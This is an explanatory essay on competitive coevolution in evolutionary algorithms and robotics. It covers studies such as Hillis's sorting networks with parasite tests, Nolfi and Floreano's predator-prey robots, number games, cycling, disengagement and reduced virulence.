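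With this kind of trade-off, the penalty for speed is the contests a robot loses because it sees less. That penalty depends on the opponents, whereas in the toy model it was constant. A predator with a narrow view loses few captures against prey that flee in a straight line, but it may lose many against prey that dodge to the side. Dodging prey can thus weaken selection for speed in two ways, by making speed less useful and by increasing the penalty for it.

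Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *CompetEvo*, allowed whole limbs to change in three simulated animals: a four-legged "ant", a six-legged "bug" and an eight-legged "spider". Five numbers described each leg, including the length and thickness of its two segments, and thicker limbs produced more force. Despite the word "evolution" in the full title, the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust body and behaviour together. Each player trained against past versions of the other.

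The animals' bodies evolved differently in two contests. In run-to-goal, where each animal tries to be first to reach a line behind its opponent, the animals developed sturdier limbs in the direction of travel and mostly thinner thighs, which Huang and colleagues attribute to saving energy. Some used heavy front legs to throw themselves forward and moved much faster than the original bodies could. In sumo, where an animal wins by pushing its opponent out of the ring or knocking it over, most legs developed thick lower segments, and some spiders grew legs of unequal length, which helped them balance.

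Agents with changed bodies won more often than agents with the original bodies in all six matchups within a species. The results against other species were less consistent. In run-to-goal, the modified bug, despite its size and strength, lost to the much smaller original ant, which could crawl underneath it, lift it off the ground and carry it to the goal.

These results show that different contests favour different bodies, but they don't show how much of the change came from improving opponents. The scoring rule also rewarded speed directly. For roughly the first 100 rounds of training, agents were rewarded for moving fast in the right direction and using little energy. The main training kept similar rewards but gradually reduced their weight to zero by round 1,000. Sumo training continued for another 1,000 rounds with rewards only for the outcome. Run-to-goal training ended at round 1,000,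 so its faster bodies developed while agents were still receiving some reward for movement. A control with frozen opponents would show how much of the speed this reward could produce alone.

An earlier experiment makes the effect of opponents easier to see, though its evidence is mostly descriptive. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures whose bodies and controllers could both change, in the contest over a cube that Miconi and Channon later studied. Two creatures start on opposite sides of the cube and have eight seconds to gain control of it. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are their final distances from the cube, the first creature's score is

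$$f_1 = 1 + \frac{d_2 - d_1}{d_1 + d_2},$$

with a further adjustment when a creature surrounds the cube. Halving one's own distance has exactly the same effect on this score as doubling the opponent's. A creature can therefore gain by reaching the cube or by keeping its rival away from it.

Early in a run, many creatures could not reach the cube at all, so selection rewarded any kind of locomotion that brought them closer. Once both sides could reach it, some creatures evolved to push the opponent away, cover the cube, or move it and follow. As opponents improved, reaching the cube became less valuable by itself, and controlling it became more valuable. In other runs, one side quickly found a good strategy and the other never developed an effective counter.

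Sims also collected the best creatures from many runs and made them compete. The overall winner batted the cube aside very quickly with one arm and caught it with the other. It only narrowly beat an arm-like creature that could sense where the cube had gone and follow it. A larger creature could beat some opponents by a wide margin by walking away with the cube, but it was slow to reach the cube and tended to lose to faster opponents.

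## When has coevolution succeeded where a fixed opponent failed?

The first success came from a problem without a chase or fight. In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) evolved sorting networks, which put numbers in order by following the same list of instructions whatever the numbers are. Each instruction, called a comparator, compares the numbers at two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Three comparators can sort any three numbers by comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. The challenge is to sort every possible input with as few comparators as possible.

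Bose and Nelson conjectured in 1962 that their 65-comparator sorting network for 16 inputs was the smallest possible, but other researchers found networks with fewer comparators three times in the next seven years.

| Network for 16 inputs | Year | Comparators |
|---|---|---|
| Bose and Nelson | 1962 | 65 |
| Batcher; Floyd and Knuth | 1964 | 63 |
| Shapiro | 1969 | 62 |
| Green | 1969 | 60 |
| Evolved without coevolving tests | 1990 | 65 |
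| Evolved with coevolving tests | 1990 | 61 |

*Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) likewise gives the coevolved network one more comparator than the best known design. Green's 60-comparator network still seems to be the record for 16 inputs, because Dobbelaere's *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs* lists improvements from 18 inputs upwards but none for 16. As of August 2026, according to *Optimal sorting networks*, researchers had proved the minimum size only for up to 12 inputs, so nobody knows whether 60 is the minimum for 16.

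### Sorting networks and their parasites

In the runs without coevolving tests, Hillis placed 65,536 networks on a grid, where they mated with their neighbours. Each network had two lists of 60 comparators. It used the shared comparator once where the lists agreed and both comparators where they differed, so it could have between 60 and 120 in total. Most of the good human designs begin with the same 32 comparators, so Hillis put those into every starting network and filled in the rest at random.

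A network's fitness was the share of inputs it sorted correctly, estimated from a random sample. The better half of the population reproduced. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 comparators, no better than the 1962 design.

Hillis identified two causes. First, populations got stuck at local optima, where they could seldom improve a reasonable network without first making it worse. Second, the tests became saturated, with almost every surviving network passing most of them after the first few generations.

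This second problem can be severe. A network that sorts every sequence of 16 zeros and ones will sort any input, so a complete check takes $2^{16}$, or 65,536, tests. Suppose a network fails 66 of them, about 0.1%. A random sample of 20 tests has only about a 2% chance of including at least one of the 66. In the other 98% of samples, the faulty network scores as well as a perfect one. A sample drawn only from the 66 would always expose the fault.

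Hillis therefore evolved the tests too. A second population, the "parasites", shared the grid with the networks. Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 test inputs. Its fitness was the number of these inputs that the network at the same location failed to sort, while the network's fitness depended on sorting them. With this change, the best network had 61 comparators.

The parasites addressed both problems. Parasites that exposed faults left more offspring, so each network needed only a few tests and each generation took less computation. The more common a flaw became, the more it reduced a network's fitness, because parasites that exploited it had more victims and spread. Populations with a fixed fitness criterion tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while those with parasites did not get stuck even after tens of thousands.

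This result avoids much of the trouble with measuring progress in coevolution, because anyone can count the comparators and run all 65,536 tests. Why the method worked is less clear. Hillis compares the best networks found but doesn't say how many runs produced them, and the runs with parasites seem to have gone on for longer. Evolution also started with 32 comparators supplied, so if those survived, it had to find only 29 of the 61. Hillis also tried changing the tests over time and across the grid without evolving them, but he describes only the coevolving version in detail, so perhaps any steady change of tests would have done nearly as well.

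### Is it enough to keep changing the tests?

Pagie and Hogeweg (1997) compared coevolving tests with random ones on a different problem, evolving programs to match a mathematical function. The function was

$$f(x, y) = \frac{x^4}{1 + x^4} + \frac{y^4}{1 + y^4},$$

and the tests were 676 points on a 26 × 26 grid. Williams (2004), in *An Examination of Coevolutionary Learning*, repeated the work with more runs and two further methods.

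The lattice held 2,500 programs, each a formula built from $x$, $y$, random constants and the four arithmetic operations. Under coevolution, each lattice cell also held one test point. A program's fitness depended on its average error on the nine nearest tests, while a test scored well if the program in its own cell made a large error on it. Mutation could move a test one step along the grid. A run succeeded if it produced a program that came within 0.01 of the right answer at all 676 points and survived for 50 generations. Williams stopped unsuccessful runs after 500 generations.

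| Tests that determined a program's fitness | Successes in the original runs | Successes in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| Nine nearby coevolving tests | 9 of 20 (45%) | 39 of 50 (78%) |
| All 2,500 coevolving tests | – | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| Nine random tests, redrawn each generation | 7 of 20 (35%) | 7 of 50 (14%) |
| All 676 points, with more credit for those that few programs solve | – | 6 of 50 (12%) |
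| All 676 points, weighted equally | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |

The fixed opponent's failure, shown in the last row, is strange because its test set contained every point that counted towards success, so overfitting to a few of them can't be the reason. It also used about 75 times as many tests per program as the nine-test methods.

Pagie and Hogeweg concluded that using few tests helped the search. A program tested on every point has to reduce its error everywhere at once, whereas one tested on a small sample can solve part of the problem first and the rest later. Suppose program A is exactly right at half the points and wrong by 1 at the others, and program B is wrong by 0.3 everywhere. On the full set, A's average error is 0.5 and B's is 0.3, so B always wins, even though A may contain half of the correct formula. On nine random points, A wins whenever it is wrong on at most two of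 them, which happens about 9% of the time. That may be often enough to keep A's half of the formula in the population. The replication fits this account, because exact solutions mostly appeared through sudden large improvements, and runs on the full set made only small adjustments.

In the original runs, evolving tests added very little to this. The difference between nine successes and seven is well within chance, and Pagie and Hogeweg wrote that coevolving tests were "not much more efficient" than random ones in this two-variable problem. In the replication, however, the gap is 78% to 14%, far too large for chance.

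Williams explained part of the disagreement. The original runs started every test at the same point near the centre of the grid, while the replication used random starting points. When Williams used the original starting point, coevolution's success rate fell to roughly the original level. The random method's drop from 35% to 14% remains unexplained, despite help from Pagie. It may be due to chance, which would produce a difference at least that large about 9% of the time with only 20 and 50 runs.

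One of the two added methods kept the population varied by giving more credit for rarely solved points, but only 12% of its runs succeeded. Variety, a popular explanation for coevolution's success, was therefore not enough on its own. The other method scored each program on the entire population of evolving tests and succeeded in 52% of runs, still fewer than with the nine nearest. Williams suggests that tests can exploit the weaknesses of particular programs when both stay close together. When programs were scored on all 2,500 tests, they kept losing the ability to solve some points, and the tests kept returning to those points.

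### Tests that learned to deceive

Pagie and Mitchell, in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search* (2002), described more precisely what the tests had evolved to do. They evolved cellular automata, here rows of 149 cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and all update together under one rule. The task was to turn the whole row to 1s if it began with a majority of 1s, and to 0s otherwise. This is hard because each cell responds only to its own state and those of three neighbours on either side.

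A mediocre rule can use a shortcut. It gives 0 as the majority unless the row contains a solid block of about seven 1s, which it then expands to fill the row. Long blocks of 1s tend to occur in rows with many 1s, so rules of this kind correctly classify 55% to 72% of random rows close to an even split. Better rules use moving boundaries between patterns to send signals along the row, and usually score above 72%.

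Each run evolved 900 rules for 5,000 generations and scored each rule on nine nearby rows. Of the 100 runs with evolving rows, 86 found one of the better rules, compared with 2 of the 100 runs with random rows.

The rows had evolved to exploit the shortcut. A row with only ten 1s is an easy case, but the shortcut gives the wrong answer if seven of them are side by side. While the rules relied on the shortcut, rows with such blocks became far more common than expected by chance, which put those rules under strong pressure to change.

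Pagie and Mitchell then removed the deception but kept the rest of the coevolution. In this version, a test specified only the number of 1s in a row, and the computer arranged them at random each time. The number of successful runs fell from 86 to 23. Adjusting the difficulty of the tests therefore accounts for the rise from 2 to 23, and evolving particular patterns accounts for most of the further rise to 86.

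In successful runs, the best rules from the full version averaged 76% on random rows, compared with 80% when the tests could not form patterns, perhaps because the full version's rules had adapted to peculiar, deceptive tests. Part of the difference could also come from the full version having 86 successful runs rather than 23, since the larger group probably includes more runs that found a good rule late and had less time to refine it. Someone who can do many runs and needs only one excellent rule might still prefer the version without patterns, even though it fails more often.

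A row scored nothing if the rule classified it correctly. If the rule misclassified it, its score rose with its distance from an even split. The highest scores therefore went to easy cases that the rule got wrong. Without some restraint of this kind, evolving tests can become so hard that no rule passes them, and selection stops. A fixed opponent can be too hard in the same way from the first generation, as happened with Nolfi and Floreano's robots.

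### Chasing, waiting, running and hiding

In the 1998 experiments, predator and prey were both Kheperas, small two-wheeled robots, in a square arena 47 cm across with high white walls. Both had eight infrared sensors with a range of 3 to 4 cm. The predator also had a camera with a 36° field of view, and the prey carried a black marker that showed up against the walls. To compensate, the prey could drive at up to 160 mm per second, fast enough to cross the arena in about three seconds, while the predator could reach only 80.

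Each robot's controller was a simple neural network that converted sensor readings into two wheel speeds ten times a second. Evolution could change only the strengths of the connections and the thresholds of the output units. Each of the 100 predators and 100 prey competed once against each of the best opponents from the previous ten generations. A contest ended when the predator touched the prey or after 50 seconds, and the winner scored 1 and the loser 0. The 20 best robots on each side then produced five mutated offspring each. Nolfi and Floreano ran this for 100 generations and repeated it ten times. The results come from simulation, although the researchers also ran the basic experiment on real robots and found similar performance and dynamics.

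In all ten replications, the predators alternated between two broad strategies and so did the prey. The table gives the usual winner.

| | Prey keeps still, often near a wall | Prey drives fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Predator chases** | Predator | Prey |
| **Predator waits and strikes when prey comes close** | Prey | Predator |

Each strategy has an effective reply, so no cell of this table is a Nash equilibrium. When predators chase and prey keep still, the prey do better by driving fast, because predators half as fast can't catch them. The predators then do better by waiting, since fast prey that can barely see will eventually run into them. Against waiting predators, the prey do better by keeping still. Chasing then works again, and the cycle restarts.

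Speed first helped the robot prey and later hurt them. When predators lay in wait, fast prey ran into them, so selection turned against speed. The robots' score included no penalty for speed, unlike the earlier model of a chase, in which prey stopped running because the benefits of speed no longer outweighed its penalty.

In the best replication, prey began to drive fast in generation 21, stopped after 15 generations, and started again in generations 58 and 98. Predators first waited in generation 10, switched to chasing after 28 generations, and returned to waiting in generation 57. Plots of average speed and distance from the opponent support this description, since the prey form two clusters, slow and fast, each containing both early and late generations.

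The table simplifies what happened. Each strategy was a family of similar behaviours, the winner of a given match-up didn't win every time, and populations could contain more than one strategy at once. Some prey combined the two prey strategies, moving in small circles until their sensors detected a predator and then racing off. This could in principle beat both kinds of predator, but the prey had no sensors on their rear left and rear right, so they sometimes detected a predator approaching from there too late.

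*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes related runs with a time-based score, including three with real robots. One simulated run went through a similar sequence. Prey that raced along the walls met "spider" predators, which backed against a wall and waited. The spiders' bodies reflected less infrared light than the white walls, so the prey detected them too late.

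In that run, predators also became so good at catching the prey that they lost the ability to avoid walls. They nearly always caught the prey before they could hit a wall, so selection no longer preserved the skill.

### More memory, better eyes and more arenas

In the basic experiment, the average result in the master tournament, where champions of all generations compete against each other, did not rise over the 100 generations. Nolfi and Floreano tried three changes that might produce steadier progress.

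The first was a hall of fame, in which each robot met ten opponents drawn at random from all earlier generations instead of the latest ten champions. Tournament results rose steadily and came close to the maximum. The robots used the same families of strategies but kept them for longer, so evolution could refine them. When the best robots from the ten runs of each method played each other, those trained with the hall of fame tended to be better. However, their advantage was smaller than expected from the tournament results, and it varied a lot between runs.

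The second change gave the prey a camera with a 240° field of view. This let the prey see predators coming, so they could improve their escapes without switching to a completely different strategy. Both sides now improved over the generations when they faced only the other side's ten latest champions, although the prey generally had the advantage.

Adding the hall of fame to this version raised the tournament results further. But in the matches between the two methods mentioned earlier, robots trained without the hall of fame tended to win. Their advantage was again uneven, and hall-of-fame predators caught the other method's prey more often than prey from their own method. This suggests that when coevolution is already making progress, meeting old opponents uses up contests that would be better spent on current ones. Later tests of the hall of fame used other tasks.

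For the third change, Nolfi and Floreano removed the prey's camera and divided each robot's ten contests among five arenas of different sizes, some with obstacles and one with an inner wall and a doorway. They reasoned that avoiding obstacles is useful whatever the opponent does, so sudden strategy changes that lose this skill should be less likely to spread. Some runs showed clear progress, but the average rose only slightly, and only in the first 20 generations.

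These changes affected how long an arms race lasted, but they don't show whether a single population trained against one good fixed opponent would have done just as well.

### One population against a fixed champion

Nolfi and Floreano took the champions, the best coevolved robots, stopped them evolving, and used each as the only opponent for a new population that started from scratch. The new robots had the same 100 generations and ten contests per generation. When the champions came from the basic arena, the version with the prey's camera or the five arenas, the new predators learned to catch the champion prey and the new prey learned to escape the champion predators, with results at or near the maximum.

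The outcome was different in a harder setting. The robots had light sensors instead of cameras, and each carried a small lamp on top so that the other could roughly judge its direction and distance. The arena was 60 cm across and contained 13 cylindrical obstacles. Both sides improved under coevolution, and predators from the earliest generations could catch hardly any of the prey that evolved later.

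Most of the coevolved prey had learned to wait until a predator was about 10 cm away before fleeing. The predator then had to follow a target twice as fast as itself. Waiting also kept the prey from running head-on into a predator, which had been the weakness of prey that always drove fast.

The researchers then used the best prey from each of the ten coevolutionary runs as a fixed opponent. In 8 of the 10 new runs, even the best predators caught it less than 15% of the time. By contrast, the best coevolved predators caught the best coevolved prey at least 25% of the time in 9 of 10 cases.

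Training against a fixed opponent failed because nearly all the early predators scored zero. A few made one catch by luck, but their offspring usually failed to repeat it. Nolfi and Floreano call this the bootstrap problem.

The effect is easy to estimate from the experiment's selection rule. Each of 100 predators has ten contests, and the best 20 reproduce, with ties broken at random. Suppose 99 predators are equally good and the other catches the prey twice as often.

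| Prey | Catch rate of the 99 | Catch rate of the better predator | Chance that the better predator reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 0.1% | 0.2% | About 21% |
| Ordinary | 10% | 20% | About 52% |

If selection ignored skill, a predator would reproduce 20% of the time. The better predator reproduces barely more often than that against the very good prey, because it usually scores zero, like nearly all the other predators. Selection strongly favours the same relative improvement when the prey are ordinary.

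Coevolution avoids this difficulty because early predators face early prey, which are also poor. By the time the prey improve, the predators have improved too. Wang and colleagues handled the same problem manually, starting their Go adversary against weak early versions of KataGo.

This is only moderate evidence for coevolution. The gap between under 15% and at least 25% is real but not enormous, and training against a fixed opponent worked in 2 of the 10 runs. The coevolved predators had also evolved alongside prey of that kind, so catching such prey doesn't show skill against prey from elsewhere.

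The all-or-nothing score probably mattered a great deal. If a predator had earned something for getting close to the prey, as pursuers did in Cliff and Miller's simulations, selection could have started. The designer could also begin with an easy version of the task and raise the difficulty in stages. Both remedies require the designer to know which partial successes lead towards full ones. If the designer chooses badly, evolution may perfect a partial success and go no further. Coevolution needs less such guidance, but it provides suitable opponents only if the two sides stay fairly close in ability.

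The failure was also one-sided. In the same arena, prey that evolved from scratch against the best coevolved predators became very good at escaping them. Prey with random controllers presumably escape some of the time, so their scores would have differed from the start. Whether a fixed opponent is too strong or too weak therefore depends on whether the agents now in training get different results against it.

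### Champions that fell to beginners

When the prey had a camera, and in some of the runs with five arenas, coevolved robots improved against a growing range of opponents. But 100 generations of evolution from scratch against any one of these champions, as a fixed opponent, were almost always enough to beat it.

Like the adversaries' wins against KataGo, these wins don't mean that the champions were poor overall. Nolfi and Floreano describe the new robots as specialists but report no matches between these robots and other opponents.

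The same results led Nolfi and Floreano to view populations that keep changing strategy more favourably. If no single behaviour beats every opponent, or evolution is very unlikely to find one, the best available response is to adopt whatever beats the current opponent and be ready to change again. They speculate that such conditions would favour robots that can adjust within their own lifetime, which none of the robots in these experiments could do.

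### A training partner that could be beaten

Training from scratch against a fixed opponent can work well when the opponent is beatable and the score registers small improvements. In *Evolution of Human-Competitive Agents in Modern Computer Games* (2006), Priesterjahn, Kramer and colleagues evolved characters for Quake III, a fast shooting game with a built-in computer-controlled player, or bot.

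Each character carried a list of rules, 100 in the main experiment. A rule paired a small map of the surroundings with an action, such as running forward, turning or firing. Ten times a second, the character compared its surroundings with the maps in its list and performed the action for the closest match. Evolution started from random rules. In every generation, 60 characters each fought the game's bot for one minute, and fitness depended on the damage a character dealt minus the damage it took.

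With this score, a character that lost badly could rank above one that lost worse, so there was no bootstrap problem. The best characters overtook the bot after five to seven generations. After 72 generations, the very best dealt up to 3,400 points more damage in a minute than they received.

When the score weighted damage dealt and damage taken equally from the start, some populations learned to run away. Fleeing reduced the damage they took, while a character that begins to fight back usually scores worse before it improves. When damage dealt always counted double, the characters tended to be suicidal. Priesterjahn and colleagues therefore started with damage dealt at double weight and gradually lowered it to equal weight over about 30 generations.

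For coevolution, they paired characters from two populations, so that each fought one opponent from the other population per generation. After 200 generations, which took more than a week, the final characters fought the game's bot. They performed about as well as the bot, and some beat it by up to 1,000 points. They moved less smoothly than the characters trained against a fixed opponent, and a run of more than 300 generations improved their results only slightly.

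The comparison between 3,400 and 1,000 is heavily biased towards fixed training, because the bot was the training opponent for that group and a held-out opponent for the other. The characters from fixed training could have learned to exploit the bot's habits, and Priesterjahn and colleagues note that it always played the same way. The coevolved characters had never met it, so their wins are better evidence of skill that carries over to new opponents. Coevolution also had a noisy measure of fitness because characters were paired one against one.

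The two groups did not fight each other or a second bot that was new to both, so the experiment doesn't show which method produced better players. Its more practical finding is that coevolution reached the level of a hand-written bot without training against one, which is useful for games that have no such bot.

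## Why do arms races cycle or stall?

Coevolution works well when each side keeps facing opponents of about its own ability, but nothing guarantees that this will happen. In Nolfi and Floreano's basic arena, predators and prey kept returning to strategies they had abandoned. The causes are hard to study in robots because a predator's ability can only be measured against particular prey. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, therefore used agents that are just numbers. In their "number games", an observer can see how good each agent is, but selection depends only on which agents win.

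### Winning while getting worse

In the simplest game, each agent is a whole number from 0 to 100, and the higher number wins. Noble's *Co-evolutionary Design II* reports that when two populations of 25 played this game, with each agent meeting 15 opponents from the other population, both populations climbed to the maximum.

Coevolution did much worse when each agent was a list of numbers. In one version, two agents are compared only at the position where their numbers differ least, and the agent with the higher number there wins. This rule can produce a cycle with just two numbers per agent.

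| Contest | Difference in first number | Difference in second number | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 6) against (4, 5) | 3 | 1 | (1, 6), because 6 > 5 |
| (4, 5) against (2, 4) | 2 | 1 | (4, 5), because 5 > 4 |
| (2, 4) against (1, 6) | 1 | 2 | (2, 4), because 2 > 1 |

If an agent's true quality is the sum of its two numbers, a population at (4, 5) has a quality of 9. It loses to a mutant at (1, 6), whose quality is 7, and that mutant loses to one at (2, 4), whose quality is 6. After two replacements the population's quality has fallen by a third, and (4, 5) can come back and restart the cycle.

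The decline can also continue without a cycle. In the sequence

$$(10, 10) \to (11, 8) \to (9, 9) \to (10, 7) \to (8, 8),$$

every agent beats the one before it, yet the total falls by one each time. The last agent would lose to the first. Watson and Pollack used ten numbers per agent, and Noble notes that selection could push true quality down in their experiments, which is different from random drift.

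How often this happens depends on the game. Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, analysed a single agent made up of two numbers. A random mutant replaces the agent whenever the mutant wins. If mutations are spread evenly over a disc around the agent, as they assumed, half of the winning mutations lower the total of the two numbers. But winning mutations that raise the total change it more. When the largest possible mutation has size 1, they add 0.85 on average, while those that lower it subtract 0.35. The agent therefore improves steadily, at about 41% of the speed it would have if the total decided every contest.

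Funes and Pujals proved that under other rules, where the winning mutations cancel out exactly, the agent wanders at random, and larger populations don't help. In another game, which they call deceiving, the average winning mutation leads to agents that lose to their own ancestors almost every time. Generating many mutants and keeping the winner of a tournament among them solves that problem.

Progress can also break down near the best possible agent. If both numbers have a maximum of 100, an agent at (99, 99) has little room to improve, but a mutant at (100, 95) still beats it. Funes and Pujals found that the agent stays near the optimum without reaching it. They suggest that smaller mutations near the limit might help.

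Bucci and Pollack showed in *Focusing versus Intransitivity* that a large class of coevolution problems closely resembles number games, so these games are less artificial than they look. Cycles also occur in nature. Cartlidge gives the example of side-blotched lizards, whose males have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males overpower blue males, yellow males mate secretly with the orange males' females, and blue males guard their mates too well for yellow males to succeed. Sinervo and Lively found that the frequencies of the three types oscillated over six years.

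### Is cycling always a failure?

Nolfi and Floreano regard cycling between strategies as the best available response when no general strategy is within reach. They predict that coevolution will produce increasingly general strategies only where such strategies exist and evolution can reach them by modifying current ones. Otherwise, selection should favour agents that are easy to change, so that a few mutations can turn a predator that chases into one that waits.

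This argument doesn't justify cycling in the number game, where an agent with the maximum in every position never loses, so a population that cycles below that maximum is missing a general solution. The argument is also weaker when agents can choose moves at random. Unlike a player that mixes rock, paper and scissors evenly, a cycling population uses the moves one after another, so an opponent that knows which move is currently common can beat it.

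Cycling is also a practical problem because the agent that a run produces depends on when the run stops, as in the toy model of a chase. Experimenters who need one strong agent therefore often keep older opponents among those it must face, which greatly reduced the number of cycles among champions in *Digital Red Queen*. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) attributes cycling and several related failures to the lack of a reference for evaluation that is stable but keeps improving.

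### When every agent gets the same score

Disengagement can stop progress even in the one-number game, where no cycle is possible. Noble reports that when each agent met one opponent instead of 15, the two populations periodically disengaged. Suppose only 10% of the opponents would give different results against a good agent and a slightly better one. A single random opponent then has a 10% chance of revealing the difference, while a random sample of 15 has a 79% chance.

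Cartlidge explains how ordinary selection can cause disengagement. Suppose nearly every evader escapes from every pursuer. Pursuers can then be ranked only by how they do against the few evaders that some of them can catch. But those evaders score lowest on their side, so they leave the fewest offspring. Eventually every evader scores 100% and every pursuer scores zero.

From then on, chance determines which agents reproduce. A pursuer that is slightly faster than the rest, but still too slow to catch anything, has no advantage, so speed drifts at random, as do the evaders' traits. Cartlidge and Bullock (2003) warn in *Caring versus Sharing* that near-optimal populations are likely to degenerate during such a period, because random changes to a very good agent usually make it worse.

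Cartlidge sees a possible natural parallel to disengagement in predators that chased hoofed prey over flat ground. In the fossil record, the predators' limbs were less well adapted to running than their prey's for much of the last 60 million years. Any disengagement can't have been complete, since the predators evidently caught enough to survive.

When populations disengage, all the agents in a population get the same or nearly the same score, but this can also happen because they met an uninformative sample of opponents. To find out which has happened, an experimenter can freeze both populations and play every agent against every opponent. If the scores now differ, larger samples will restore selection. If they don't, the populations have fully disengaged.

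Identical scores can even be a sign of success. Once every sorting network sorts every possible input, all the tests score zero. But the tests then drift, and may become too easy to expose new faults in the networks.

Bader-Natal and Pollack, in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, point out that records of champions can miss failures like this because they contain little information about the rest of the population. Their method saves whole populations and compares the newest with the oldest by their average results against all the saved opponents. For 100 generations with 40 agents on each side, playing every saved agent against every saved opponent takes 16 million contests. Saving only every tenth generation cuts this to 160,000.

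The comparison also depends on how far back the record goes. If a cycle takes 20 generations and the oldest saved population is 20 generations old, it will look like the current population, as if nothing had changed in between.

### Rewarding opponents that sometimes lose

Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy is to stop giving the highest fitness to opponents that always win. They call it reduced virulence, after parasites that do less harm to their hosts. The myxoma virus, which Australia introduced in 1950 to control rabbits, at first killed over 99% of those it infected. Milder strains later became common, partly because a rabbit that dies quickly has less time to pass on the virus.

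In the algorithm, the "parasites" are the tests and the "hosts" are the agents they test. A parasite's score $x$ is its number of wins divided by the highest number that any parasite achieved in that generation. Its fitness is

$$f(x, \lambda) = \frac{2x}{\lambda} - \frac{x^2}{\lambda^2},$$

where $\lambda$, between 0.5 and 1, sets the virulence. Fitness is highest when $x = \lambda$.

Suppose each parasite meets 20 hosts and the best one wins all 20 contests, so that $x = 1$. With $\lambda = 0.75$, its fitness is $2/0.75 - 1/0.75^2 \approx 0.89$. A parasite that wins 15 contests does better, with a fitness of 1.

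| Hosts beaten, out of 20 | Fitness, λ = 1 | Fitness, λ = 0.75 | Fitness, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the parasites keep their usual ranking. If every parasite wins all its contests, they all have the same fitness whatever the value of $\lambda$. Under ordinary scoring, selection would remove a mutant that loses one contest in 20. But with $\lambda = 0.75$, that mutant has a fitness of 0.93 and the others have 0.89, so it tends to spread, and the hosts again have an opponent that some of them can beat.

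Cartlidge reports that reduced virulence countered disengagement in simple and complex problems and outperformed the only known competing methods. The main general-purpose alternative was Christopher Rosin's "phantom parasite", which slightly reduces the score of any parasite that wins every contest. Winning all 20 contests then counts about the same as winning 19, but a parasite still gains by winning 19 instead of 15.

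A low $\lambda$ keeps the two sides engaged when one has a large natural advantage, but it also weakens the pressure on the hosts to improve. *Autonomous Virulence Adaptation Improves Coevolutionary Optimization* (2011) describes a method that adjusts virulence during the run and reports better results than with ordinary reduced virulence on sorting networks and maze navigation.

Another remedy is to compare agents with members of their own population. Miconi and Channon, in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, evolved simulated creatures with an algorithm that removes any agent after $N$ defeats. When defeats came from contests between the two populations, severe disengagement followed. They then compared two members of the same population by how well each did against the same opponent. If both lost the contest over the cube, the one that finished closer to it counted as the winner.

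This eliminated disengagement in their experiments, but like other ways of rewarding partial success, it helps only if losing by less is a step towards winning.

### Skills that no opponent tests

Forgetting can affect a single skill while selection on other traits continues, unlike full disengagement, which removes selection on every trait. If all current prey run in straight lines, a predator's ability to follow sharp turns makes no difference to its score. Mutations that damage this ability are then neutral, or beneficial if they also make the predator slightly faster.

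A lineage can lose a skill quickly. In Nolfi and Floreano's experiments, each bit of a robot's genetic code had a 2% chance of mutating when the robot reproduced. If a skill depends on ten of those bits, the chance that a lineage goes ten generations without a mutation in any of them is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. Selection normally removes the damaged offspring, but it can't when no opponent exposes the damage.

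Another of Watson and Pollack's number games shows a similar effect. Each agent again has ten numbers, but the position where the two agents' numbers differ most decides the contest. Noble reports that the populations specialised in a few positions at a time and never produced true generalists. A position in which all the agents have similar numbers rarely decides a contest, so there is little selection to keep those numbers high.

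A master tournament shows forgetting when a later agent loses to an opponent that its ancestor could beat. Miconi and Channon call this a breakdown in the arms race. Some breakdowns are brief, while in others the lineage never regains the ability. Repeated loss and recovery suggest cycling, but a single lost match may just be noise.

One remedy is to keep testing the skill against past opponents or varied random ones. Another is resource sharing, which Cartlidge describes as a way of preserving diversity. Each opponent is worth one point, split equally among the agents that beat it. If 19 agents beat the same opponent, each gets about 0.05 points, but an agent that is the only one to beat an opponent gets the full point. Resource sharing protects a rare skill only while at least one current opponent still tests it.

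### Play that is easy on both sides

A population can also stop improving while its contests still look competitive. In 1998, Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack described "mediocre stable states", in which coevolving populations settle into play that is easy on both sides. Cartlidge gives the example of two populations of chess players who take turns to play white. If every player deliberately loses as black, each wins half of their games, as equally matched experts would.

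Nobody has to plan this arrangement, because selection responds only to the scores. A player that could also win as black would score more than 50% and spread, so the arrangement lasts only if mutations rarely produce such a player. That is plausible when no player in the population has needed to play black well.

In Cartlidge's other example, one population generates coin tosses and another predicts them. Ideally, each predictor would guess heads or tails at random. But if half of the predictors always guess heads and the other half always guess tails, they also win 50% of the time on average, even though a generator that always produces heads would always beat the tails predictors.

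In *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, Blair and Pollack describe how players can also settle into a narrow style of play. If both sides usually steer the game into one type of position, selection favours players that are good in those positions, and such players gain by steering the game there again. They can end up skilled in a small part of the game and helpless against an outsider that plays differently.

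Arms races seem less likely to cycle or stall in backgammon. Blair and Pollack started with a neural network whose weights were all zero and repeatedly played it against slightly altered copies of itself. Whenever a copy won enough games, they moved the network's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's. The final player won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a strong program trained on the preferences of human experts.

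They suggest several reasons for this success. Dice force players into positions they would not otherwise choose, draws are impossible, and almost any position can lead to any other later in the game. Players can also improve at several aspects of the game independently. These explanations are hypotheses, but they fit Cartlidge's observation that coevolution has been less successful in other games.

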